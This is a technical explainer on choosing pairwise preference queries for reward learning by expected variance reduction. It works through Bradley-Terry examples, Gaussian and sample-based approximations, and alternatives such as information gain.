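# Choosing preference queries by expected variance reduction when the labeler may decline to answer

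## What is being chosen when a learner picks comparisons for a person to judge?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what people want from it. People compare two examples of the machine's behaviour at a time and pick the better one. A program fits a reward model to their answers, which is a function that scores how good each piece of behaviour is. Training then pushes the machine towards behaviour with high scores. The method developed in robotics and simulated control, and is now central to tuning large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

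Each answer takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs people see. The simplest policy is to draw pairs at random. In active learning, the learner instead chooses its own training examples. One rule for choosing is to estimate how much an answer to each candidate comparison would reduce uncertainty about the reward, discount that estimate by the chance that the person will decline to answer, and ask the comparison with the highest result.

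### Two clips of a walking robot

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Demonstrating the behaviour doesn't solve this if the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. But a person who can neither program nor perform the behaviour can often still recognise it, and the researchers found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

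One of their tasks used Walker, a simulated robot whose three limbs meet at a single joint. Contractors watched two clips of it, each about a second and a half long, and were told to "select the one in which better things happen". The better clip was the one in which the central joint moved further to the right. If the two clips were roughly equal on that, the one with the higher joint was better.

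The learner chooses a query, which is a pair of clips and the question of which is better. Each clip is called a segment and shows a stretch of behaviour short enough for a person to judge. The person who answers is the labeler, though in many experiments a program with access to the true reward answers instead. With a language model, a segment is one reply, and a query compares two replies to the same prompt.

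The learner is the program that fits the reward model and picks the queries. It has no access to the instructions about Walker, so it must infer the reward from the clips and answers.

### From rewards to answers

Working back requires an assumption about how rewards give rise to answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two segments, the probability that the labeler prefers A is

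$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

In this model, the probability that a labeler prefers segment A to segment B is the logistic function of the reward gap, R(A) − R(B). A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A labeler who fits the model therefore errs most often when the two segments have almost the same reward, and hardly ever when one is far better. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every segment's reward changes no prediction.

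Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the Bradley–Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. A rival model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and the two usually fit data about equally well. The assumption that errors vanish as the gap between options grows is more doubtful, since a tired contractor can press the wrong key on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is a coin toss, which caps the predicted probability of the better clip winning at 95%.

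The reward function can be anything from a weighted sum to a deep neural network. The weighted sum is the easiest to analyse. It multiplies a few measured features of each segment by weights and adds the results, so R(A) = w·φ(A), where φ(A) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, uses a reward of this form because it keeps the calculations tractable. The reward gap is then w·x, where x = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference, and the chance that the labeler prefers A is the logistic function of w·x. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents the same model as ordinary logistic regression with x as the input.

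Suppose the features in Walker are distance moved to the right and height of the central joint. In this example with invented numbers, clip A scores 0.8 higher than clip B on distance and 0.4 lower on height, so x = (0.8, −0.4). A labeler who puts a weight of 3 on distance and 1 on height has a reward gap of 2.0 and picks A 88% of the time. If the weights are swapped, the gap is −0.4 and the labeler picks A 40% of the time.

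### Uncertainty as variance

Before any answers arrive, the learner has a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward models. The likelihood is the probability of the labeler's actual answer under each of those models, and Bradley-Terry supplies it. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the posterior, the distribution over reward models after the answer:

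$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses this update for pairs of robot trajectories, starting from a uniform prior. The posterior after each answer becomes the prior for the next.

Suppose that only the two sets of weights above, (3, 1) and (1, 3), are possible, and that they start out equally likely. The probability that the labeler picks A is 88% under the first set and 40% under the second. If the labeler picks A, the posterior is therefore 69% for the first set and 31% for the second. If the labeler picks B, the shift is larger, to 83% for the second set.

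Variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, measures the remaining uncertainty. The weight on distance starts with a variance of 1, which falls to 0.86 if the labeler picks A and to 0.55 if the labeler picks B. A reward with many weights has many variances, and a common summary is their sum. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of methods for planning experiments, calls the goal of minimizing this sum Bayesian A-optimality. The survey begins with the textbook case, where a measurement depends linearly on the unknowns and the noise is normal. In that case the variance after the measurement is the same whatever the result, so an experimenter can calculate it in advance. With two-way answers, the remaining variance depends on the answer, as the 0.86 and the 0.55 show, so the learner has to average it over the possible answers. The expected variance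 reduction is the current variance minus that average.

In a different pair of clips, A leads by 0.5 on both distance and height. Both sets of weights give a reward gap of 2.0 and predict A with 88% probability, so the posterior stays at even odds whichever clip the labeler picks. The query takes the labeler the same few seconds as before, but the learner gains no information about which set of weights is right. Such queries are common in a random draw, because many clips are plainly better or worse than others on any sensible reading of the task.

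In real problems, the possible weights form a continuum and the posterior has no simple formula, so programs approximate it by drawing a large sample of weight vectors from it. This works for a handful of weights, but Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that it takes a lot of computation for neural networks. The popular substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose differences are used to approximate the spread of the posterior. Zhou and Biyik's method keeps the Bayesian update but confines it to a small subspace of the network's parameters.

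### Why answers are scarce

A two-way answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that the learner could predict with 88% confidence carries about half a bit. Even half a bit overstates the answer's value, because part of the unpredictability comes from the labeler's own wavering. In the second Walker query, all of it did. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one clip and slows down in the other. The clips contain a lot of detail, but the person's answer shows only which one they chose.

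A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds on an average query. At four seconds each, judging every pair would take 555 hours. The experiments used between half an hour and five hours of human time.

How much it matters which comparisons the learner picks depends on what labels cost relative to everything else. For the Atari video games in the 2017 study, 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and the researchers concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Labels cost so little there because the clips lasted only a second or two and the labelers needed no expertise. Text takes longer to judge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study of how annotators read, people returned to a section they had already left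 in 54% of trials. They also tended to skip the ends of replies, especially in the reply they later rejected.

Work on language models now treats choosing queries as a problem of how best to spend a limited budget. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and that some pairs are more valuable than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the task as sequential design, in which each comparison should improve the reward model's accuracy as much as the annotation budget allows.

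### The loop

The procedure runs in five steps.

1. The learner assembles candidate pairs, either from a fixed collection of segments or from the agent's latest behaviour.
2. It scores each pair by how much an answer should reduce the variance of the posterior.
3. It puts the pair with the highest score to the labeler.
4. It updates the posterior with the response.
5. It returns to the candidates and scores them again, since the answer has changed what is worth asking.

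Greedy selection chooses the best next query without planning the later ones. A learner could in principle do better by planning a whole sequence of questions, with a different follow-up for each possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues note that this planning problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, and that existing techniques are greedy for that reason.

Abstention, meaning any response that gives no preference, occurs at the third step. A labeler who presses "skip" has still used time watching both clips. Abstention also affects the score in step two. A high-scoring pair is worth little if nobody will judge it, so the score must be weighted by the answer probability, the learner's estimate of the chance that the labeler will state a preference. In step four, the learner needs a rule for handling abstentions.

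The contractors in 2017 had two buttons for withholding a preference. "Tie" counted as half a vote for each clip, while "Can't tell" removed the pair from the data. The instructions for the Atari games were to use "Can't tell" only when truly confused. The rule for selecting pairs did not account for either button.

### Where the method comes from

The oldest source of methods for choosing comparisons is optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with planning measurements. Huan and colleagues begin its history with the agricultural experiments of Ronald Fisher and others in the early twentieth century. Abraham Wald formally defined the efficiency of a design in 1943, and in 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the largest expected gain in information. Most Bayesian versions required too much computation to be practical at the time.

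In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) applied the idea to machine learning. They split a learner's expected error into noise in the data, squared bias and variance. No choice of query can reduce the noise, and they assumed the bias was small, so they chose queries to reduce the variance. For each candidate input, they estimated what the learner's variance would be, on average, after seeing the output there, and they queried the input with the lowest estimate. The calculation was approximate and slow for neural networks, but quick and accurate for two simpler kinds of model. The outputs were measured quantities, such as the position of a robot arm, rather than a person's preferences.

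Comparisons of short clips came later. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed a simulated expert two brief runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. They aimed to learn the expert's policy, the rule for choosing actions, without a separate reward model. One of their selection rules chose starting states from which two policies drawn from the posterior behaved very differently. The other estimated how far the posterior would move, averaged over the two possible answers, which was closer to expected variance reduction but took more computation. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned a reward function for driving by choosing queries that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards.

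In the same year, Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to neural networks and much harder tasks. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by "the expected value of information of the query", meaning how much better off the learner would be, on average, with the answer, but they left that for future work. Instead, they trained three reward predictors on different random resamples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they meant to show, and kept the pairs on which the predicted preferences varied most across the predictors.

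Disagreement is also a variance, but it measures how far the predictors differ now, whereas expected variance reduction measures how much of the uncertainty an answer would remove. On a near-tie, disagreement can be high while the expected reduction is low, because the predictors may split evenly and the labeler's answer may be close to random. The researchers called their rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it did harm on some tasks. It is still the most common uncertainty-based rule, according to Zhou and Biyik (2026). They describe information gain, which measures the expected drop in entropy rather than variance, as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters.

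## How is a comparison scored by the uncertainty it should remove?

Suppose for now that the labeler always picks one of the two segments. A candidate query then has two possible answers, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior that would follow each one before anybody has watched the clips. Write D for the answers so far and Y for the answer to the candidate. The score is the expected variance reduction:

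$$\operatorname{EVR} = \operatorname{Var}(w \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[\operatorname{Var}(w \mid D, Y)\big]$$

As before, Var(w) is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. The posterior mean is the estimate of the weight vector with the smallest expected squared distance from the true one, and that expected squared distance equals Var(w). The score is the amount by which one more answer is expected to reduce it.

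Applying the definition directly requires two posterior updates for every candidate pair. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019), which uses comparisons to locate a person's ideal point in a space of items, starts with the goal of minimizing squared error but abandons it because of the computation required. Large collections contain too many pairs to update the posterior for every possible response while a person waits. Most of the mathematics below is meant to avoid this computation.

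### Why the score equals the movement of the mean

Take a single weight T, with current mean m. Let p be the chance that the labeler picks A, and let μ_A and μ_B be the mean of T after each answer. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, so after a given answer Y the average of T² is Var(T | Y) + μ_Y². Averaging over the two answers gives the average of T² now:

$$\mathbb{E}[T^2] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid Y)] + \mathbb{E}[\mu_Y^2]$$

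Subtract m² from both sides. The left side becomes the current variance. On the right, m is also the average of μ_A and μ_B, weighted by the chance of each answer, so the average of μ_Y² minus m² is the variance of μ_Y. This is the law of total variance, and rearranging it gives the score:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) - \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid Y)] = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_Y) = p(1-p)(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2$$

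The last step holds because μ_Y takes only two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p. With several weights, the squared difference becomes the squared distance between the two mean vectors. *HSPR* (2026), which estimates a software agent's benchmark score from a fraction of the tasks, derives the same identity to choose which task to run next, with pass and fail as the two answers. It also gives an equivalent form, the squared covariance of T and Y divided by p(1 − p), with Y coded as 1 or 0.

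A good query therefore needs an answer that is hard to predict, and μ_A and μ_B must differ. When one answer is nearly certain, p(1 − p) is tiny. If the labeler chooses by coin toss, p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter, but the answer carries no information about the weights, so μ_A and μ_B are equal and the score is zero.

One of the two answers can narrow the posterior without moving its mean. But if neither answer moves the mean, the identity implies that any narrowing after A is cancelled, on average, by widening after B.

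With a linear reward and Bradley-Terry answers, a comparison scores zero only when every weight vector that the posterior allows gives the same reward gap w·x. This is because the chance of A is an increasing function of the gap, and a quantity always has positive covariance with an increasing function of itself unless it is constant. Examples include the Walker pair in which both sets of weights gave a gap of 2.0, and any pair of identical clips.

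### Two queries, worked through

Let weight 1 be either −2 or +2 and weight 2 either −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally likely. The weights have variances of 4 and 1, totaling 5. In query P, segment A exceeds segment B by 1 on feature 1, and the two are equal on feature 2. In query Q, A exceeds B by 3 on feature 2, and the two are equal on feature 1.

For query P the reward gap is simply weight 1.

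1. If weight 1 is +2, the labeler picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. If it is −2, the probability is 0.119. The average is p = 0.5.
2. After an answer of A, Bayes' rule puts probability 0.5 × 0.881 / 0.5 = 0.881 on +2. The mean of weight 1 becomes 2 × 0.881 − 2 × 0.119 = 1.523. After an answer of B it becomes −1.523.
3. The mean of weight 2 stays at 0 either way, because the gap does not involve it.
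4. The score is 0.25 × (1.523 + 1.523)² = 2.32.

The logistic function of z minus that of −z is tanh(z/2), so the difference 0.881 − 0.119 is tanh(1). The two means are therefore ±2 tanh(1), and the score is 4 tanh(1)², or about 2.32. The variance of weight 1 falls by the same amount after either answer, from 4 to 4 − 1.523² = 1.68.

The same steps apply to query Q, where the gap is 3 or −3. The labeler picks A with probability 0.953 or 0.047, and p is again 0.5. The mean of weight 2 moves to ±tanh(1.5) = ±0.905, so the score is 0.25 × 1.810² = tanh(1.5)² = 0.82.

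An answer to Q is more reliable than an answer to P, at 95% against 88%. It removes 82% of the variance of weight 2, while an answer to P removes only 58% of the variance of weight 1. P still scores much higher because weight 1 started with four times as much variance.

Suppose the learner asks P and the labeler picks A. Asking P a second time would get another A with probability 0.79, which would raise the mean of weight 1 to 1.93. An answer of B would cancel the first answer and return the mean to 0. P's score is now 0.79 × 0.21 × 1.93² = 0.62. Q still scores 0.82, since the first answer gave no information about weight 2, so Q is the better next question.

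The second round also shows that a single answer can increase the variance. If the learner repeated P and the labeler said B, the variance of weight 1 would rise from 1.68 back to 4. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) makes the same point about estimating a success rate, where a very unlikely result can leave more uncertainty than before. An example in *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) starts with a uniform distribution over the rate, followed by three successes and then three failures. The variance is 0.027 after the third success and rises to 0.032 after the first failure. A single answer canEXCEED the current variance, but the average over the possible answers never does.

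### A formula for bell-shaped posteriors

When the weights are continuous, a common shortcut is to treat the posterior as a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the weights, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of weights.

For a normal distribution, the inverse of S is the curvature of the negative log density. By Bayes' rule, log probabilities add, so their curvatures add too. The log probability of an answer A is the log of the logistic function of w·x, and its negative has curvature p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the chance of A at that value of w. An answer of B gives the same expression. Evaluating it at the current mean, with s = p(1 − p), gives the new inverse covariance:

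$$S_{\text{new}}^{-1} = S^{-1} + s\,xx^\top$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it changes the curvature along a single direction. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a sum without inverting the whole matrix again:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \frac{s\,S x x^\top S}{1 + s\,x^\top S x}$$

The total variance is the sum of the diagonal. The diagonal of Sxxᵀ S adds up to |Sx|², the squared length of the vector Sx, so the fall in total variance is

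$$\frac{s\,|Sx|^2}{1 + s\,x^\top S x}$$

Stanford's course lists this expression as the A-optimal score for a comparison. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) applies the same criterion to linear regression, where s disappears because every measurement has the same noise. With two possible answers, s gives the most weight to pairs for which the learner's predicted probabilities of the two answers are nearly equal.

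The vector Sx holds the covariance of each weight with the reward gap, so one answer can reduce uncertainty about features on which the two segments do not differ. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an example from the problem of finding the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants or language models. Suppose A has beaten B, and C has beaten D. If B now beats C, the estimate for A rises and the estimate for D falls, though neither took part in the last comparison. This happens because the earlier comparisons linked the estimates, and S stores those links.

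The formula is cheap. It takes about d² multiplications per pair for d weights, and no sampling. It also ranks the two example queries correctly, though its values are off:

| Query | Exact score | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| P, before any answer | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Q, before any answer | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| P again, after one answer of A | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The values are too low here because the true distribution has two peaks. Weight 1 is never near zero, so the labeler always has a clear preference on P. A normal distribution with the same variance puts much of its probability near zero, where answers are close to random. In the last row the distribution is also lopsided, with 88% of the probability on one value, and the formula gives only about half of the true reduction. The formula also cannot represent an answer that raises the variance, since it subtracts the same amount whatever the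 labeler says.

The formula can also overestimate the score, even when the posterior is normal. If weight 1 had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, the exact score of P would be 1.47, but the formula would still give 2. This happens because the formula applies the curvature at the mean to the whole posterior, while the actual curvature is greatest at a gap of zero and shrinks as the gap grows in either direction. At most, a two-way answer reveals which segment is better. For a normal posterior centred on a gap of zero, that removes 2/π of the gap's variance, or about 64%, but the formula predicts that a large enough feature difference would remove nearly all of it.

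The formula makes its most serious mistakes when the expected gap is large. Suppose there is one weight with mean 6 and standard deviation 4, and the feature difference is 1. At the mean, the labeler picks A 99.8% of the time, s is 0.0025, and the formula gives a score of 0.61. But the weight has a 7% chance of being negative, and an answer of B would change its estimate substantially, so the exact score is about 4.1. A learner that relied on the formula could skip the queries that would expose a confident mistake.

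Goldberger and Rudi avoid this by averaging over the posterior instead of evaluating everything at its mean. They replace the logistic curve with a normal one, for which the averages have closed forms. In the notation used here, with v = β²xᵀSx and α = β m·x / √(1 + v), the expected fall in total variance is

$$\delta\,\frac{|Sx|^2}{x^\top S x}, \qquad \delta = \frac{v}{1+v}\cdot\frac{\phi(\alpha)^2}{\Phi(\alpha)\,\Phi(-\alpha)}$$

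Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative probability, β measures how reliable the labeler is, and δ is the share of the gap's variance that the answer should remove. Φ(α) is the overall chance of A, including uncertainty about the weights. With β = 0.59, which keeps the normal curve within about a percentage point of the logistic one, this formula gives 4.2 for the case where the simpler formula gave 0.61. It takes hardly any more computation, but it still assumes that the posterior is normal before the query, so a posterior with two peaks or a long tail remains a problem.

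Adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each exam question based on the answers so far, developed the same way. In *Bayesian item-selection criteria for adaptive testing*, van der Linden writes that Owen's 1975 procedure used a normal approximation because full Bayesian calculations were too demanding. Van der Linden argues that computers had since made the approximation unnecessary, and proposes selection rules that use the true posterior.

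### Estimating the score from samples

For a reward model, using the true posterior usually means working from random samples of it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* draws these samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The program can reuse the same M samples to estimate the effect of each possible answer. Under sample w_i, the probability of answer A is the logistic function of w_i·x. By Bayes' rule, answer A multiplies the sample's weight by that probability, and answer B multiplies it by one minus that probability. The weighted averages of the samples after answers A and B estimate μ_A and μ_B, respectively.

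```
input: posterior samples w[1..M], feature differences x[1..N]

for n in 1..N:                                # each candidate pair
    for i in 1..M:                            # each posterior sample
        q[i] = 1 / (1 + exp(-dot(w[i], x[n])))
    p    = mean(q)                            # overall chance of A
    mu_A = sum(q[i] * w[i]) / sum(q[i])
    mu_B = sum((1 - q[i]) * w[i]) / sum(1 - q[i])
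    score[n] = p * (1 - p) * squared_length(mu_A - mu_B)

ask the pair with the highest score
```

Scoring a pair takes a few passes through M samples of d weights, so the computation for N pairs grows as N × M × d. With 1,000 pairs, 1,000 samples and 10 weights, one pass takes ten million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Scoring all 499,500 pairs of a thousand clips would take about five billion multiplications per pass. A program can instead score a subsample of the pairs, an option that *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) mentions for very large collections.

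The identity behind the last line of the loop is exact for a finite set of weighted samples, as *HSPR* notes, so any error comes from the samples. With few samples, weights 1 and 2 in the running example will be correlated by chance, and an answer to Q will seem to give information about weight 1. On average, this adds about 0.3 to the estimated score of Q with 10 samples and about 0.03 with 100. The true score is 0.82, so 10 samples are too few. Unlikely answers need more samples, because if an answer of B has a 2% chance, μ_B is based on roughly 20 of every 1,000. *HSPR* used 8,192 points and checked the results against 32,768.

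Sampling of this kind is standard in the field, but methods differ in the score they compute from the samples. *Preference Construction* (2025), which covers asking a person about their preferences among several options, uses expected variance reduction. It draws samples from an approximate posterior and counts each one entirely toward the option it ranks higher, whereas the loop above uses a probability. It looks ahead with a tree search, aiming for the largest total reduction over a series of questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots learning from comparisons, also represents the posterior by M samples of the reward weights, but uses them to compute information gain.

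Neural networks need two changes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaces exact posterior samples with either the members of an ensemble or repeated runs of one network with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time. It too then computes information gain. For a variance score, a program can let T be the predicted rewards of a fixed set of segments, since the identity holds for any quantity T. Averaging the networks' weights would make little sense because two networks can give the same rewards with quite different weights. The sampling error is harder to fix, because an ensemble often has only a handful of members and each one requires a full training run.

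### Retraining for every imagined answer

Reweighting replaced a more laborious method. In *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001), Roy and McCallum proposed choosing the example whose label would most reduce a classifier's expected future error. For each unlabeled document, their program added the document to the training set with each possible label in turn, retrained the classifier, and estimated its error on the other documents in the pool. It then averaged these errors, weighting each by the current classifier's probability for that label, and requested the label of the document with the lowest average.

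Expected error reduction counts only uncertainty that affects predictions, so its target differs from the variance of the weights. It also takes much more computation. A pool of N documents requires N retrainings for each possible label, and after each one the program reclassifies the other N − 1 documents, so the work grows with the square of N. Roy and McCallum called a naive implementation hopelessly inefficient, but they made the method workable by using a naive Bayes classifier, which stores little more than word counts and can be updated with a new document by adding to them. They also considered only 250 randomly drawn candidates at a time. Choosing a query then typically took less than a second, while a person needed half a minute or more to label a document.

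In tests, the extra computation reduced the number of queries needed. When classifying posts from two newsgroups, one on computer graphics and one on a windowing system, the method reached 77% accuracy after 16 queries. The best competing method, which chose typical documents on which several classifiers disagreed, needed 68. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the two methods needed 42 and 70 queries. The tests used one simple kind of classifier, and the method's speed depended on how quickly that classifier could be retrained.

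A reward model usually has to be retrained for each possible answer. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers each, choosing a single query requires 2,000 retrained models, which takes 33 hours at one minute of training per model. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) names retraining as the general drawback of methods that reduce expected error. *Active Learning Using Uncertainty Information* (2017) also lists expected variance reduction among the retraining methods, with logistic regression as the classifier. Retraining has one advantage over reweighting, since it can reach models unlike any in the current sample. However, a single two-way answer rarely moves the posterior far enough for that to matter, unless the answer is very surprising.

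*Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues, 2022) also estimates expected error without retraining, using posterior samples. Once the model's parameters are fixed, the labels of two examples are independent. Multiplying their label probabilities within each sample and averaging over the samples therefore gives the probability of each pair of labels. These joint probabilities are enough to compute how a candidate's label would change the prediction for another example. With two possible labels, the calculation has four terms for each combination of candidate, validation example and sample. Mussmann and colleagues used 100 samples and 100 validation examples at a time with image classifiers, for which retraining on every candidate would have been infeasible.

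Their analysis also explains a result that had puzzled Roy and McCallum. The 2001 program did no better than random choice when it measured error by the share of wrong predictions. It succeeded with log loss, which also takes account of how confident each prediction is. Suppose a classifier gives an example a 70% chance of belonging to class 1, and the answer to a query would move this to 90% a third of the time and to 60% otherwise. The prediction is class 1 in every case, and the expected error stays at 30%, because that is the sum of a third of 10% and two thirds of 40%. Under a score based on wrong predictions, a query therefore has no value unless one of its answers would flip a prediction, even though several such answers together might. Variance avoids this problem because any movement of the mean counts towards the score, whether or not it changes which segment the learner expects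 to win.

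## Which uncertainty should be reduced, and are there better targets than variance?

The identity behind the score holds for any quantity T, so the learner's designer has to choose which quantity's variance to reduce. So far, T has been the vector of reward weights. The weights are convenient to work with, but their variance depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Variance of what?

Minimizing the total variance of the weights is called A-optimal design, and the query it selects can depend on the units of the features. Suppose that feature 1 in the running example is a distance, and a programmer switches to a unit half as long. Every distance doubles, so weight 1 must halve to leave the rewards unchanged. Weight 1 is now −1 or +1, and the two segments of query P differ by 2 on feature 1. The labeler sees the same clips and gives each answer with the same probability as before. But the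 variance of weight 1 has fallen from 4 to 1, and the score of P has fallen from 2.32 to 0.58. Q still scores 0.82, so the learner now asks Q first.

Multiplying a feature by c divides the variance of its weight by c². A distance in millimetres therefore adds almost nothing to the total variance, while a distance in kilometres dominates it. The usual remedy is to put the features on a common scale. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a study of how robots should choose comparisons, scales each feature to have unit variance when the robot acts at random. This removes the effect of units, but the scaling still depends on the choice of reference behaviour. A feature might hardly vary when a robot moves at random, yet vary a lot among the walks worth comparing.

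Reward gaps are a target that doesn't depend on units. Take a reference set of N pairs with feature differences z₁ to z_N, and average the expected variance reduction over their gaps w·z:

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot z_n\big]^2$$

This score stays the same if a feature doubles and its weight halves, because every gap stays the same. Suppose the reference set contains only P and Q, whose gaps have variances of 4 and 9. An answer to P reduces the variance of P's gap by 58%, and an answer to Q reduces the variance of Q's gap by 82%. The average reductions across the set are 1.16 and 3.69, so Q ranks first.

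The reference set determines which mistakes count, so it should resemble the segments that the reward model will score in use. If nearly all of those segments differ only on feature 1, P is the better question. Gaps are a better target than rewards for neural networks too, because they don't depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

### Learning only what the behaviour depends on

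Accurate gaps across a whole reference set may still be more than the task requires. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to gather food for a person in a small grid. It doesn't know how the person rates a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes are worth considering. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. Learning every reward accurately would require asking about all four foods, but two questions are enough to choose the route.

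Their method chooses each query in three steps.

1. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy on each one. Each of these candidate policies is the best policy under some reward function that is still plausible.
2. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect to collect.
3. It asks the query that should reveal the most about that difference.

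With a linear reward, the difference in return is w·g, where g is the difference between the features that the two policies collect on average. For a normal posterior, the expected fall in the variance of w·g is

$$\frac{s\,(g^\top S x)^2}{1 + s\,x^\top S x}$$

The query doesn't have to show either policy. It needs a reward gap that is strongly correlated with the difference in return.

Lindner and colleagues state the third step in terms of information gain, the expected drop in entropy. They prove that if the posterior is normal both before and after the response, the query with the highest information gain also leaves the least variance. This holds because the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance and rises with it. A two-way answer makes a normal posterior slightly non-normal, so the equivalence is only approximate for comparisons.

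Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert gave clips numerical ratings instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings with the method, the Swimmer robot's return was 2.4 below the best achievable, compared with 11.8 below for random queries and 13.3 below for queries chosen for information gain about the whole reward. For the Ant robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The reward functions that produced the better policies were not necessarily more accurate overall, which supports the argument that overall accuracy was the wrong goal.

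The advantage was smaller with comparisons. In a driving simulator, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Across eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few. Training the candidate policies also raised the computing time from about 20 hours to 80. The researchers add that the method may be a poor choice for a reward model that has to work in several environments. For example, the robot in the grid never learns the pear's value, which it might need on another grid.

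The gap between weights and behaviour exists even with a single policy. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all segments unchanged, so a learner can use queries to distinguish weight vectors that lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes two more ways to waste queries. Choosing queries by information gain about the weights treats a weight that affects only a few trajectories as equally important to one that affects them all. It also ignores where the reward model will be used, which is a problem if people judge clips from a simulator and the reward then controls a real robot.

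Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward models agree on whatever matters. The score of a query is the agreement to expect between two models drawn at random from the posterior after the answer:

$$\sum_{y \in \{A,B\}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid w)\,P(y \mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{P(y)}$$

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The program can again reuse its existing samples, but it has to use pairs of them, so each query requires M² terms instead of M.

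Expected variance reduction is a special case of this formula, with f(w, w′) = −½|w − w′|². The average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the variance, so the score is the negative of the variance expected after the answer. This differs from the expected variance reduction only by the current variance, which is the same for every query. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain also fits the formula if f may depend on the answers so far.

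They tried three versions of f. One measured how well each reward model predicted the other's choices on pairs from the setting where the reward would be used. In one test, a learner asked about one make of arm to learn where a feeding robot should hold a spoon, then had to apply the reward to another make. In another, it learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new scores beat information gain on every measure of agreement in the study, partly because each score was designed to target one of those measures. On the forum comments, however, the version based on predicted choices did best even on the measure that another version was meant to optimize. All the answers came from a simulated labeler that chose the better option about 95% of the time.

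### Information gain

Written as a formula, the information gain of a query is

$$I(w;Y) = H(w \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(w \mid D, Y)\big]$$

The entropy of a distribution over many weights is hard to compute. But the information that the answer carries about the weights equals the information that the weights carry about the answer, so the same quantity can be written as

$$I(w;Y) = H(Y \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(Y \mid w)\big]$$

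If q_i is the probability of answer A under posterior sample i, and p is the average of the q_i, the estimated information gain is h(p) minus the average of h(q_i), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a two-way answer. The loop that computes expected variance reduction already produces all of these probabilities, so information gain takes about the same amount of computation.

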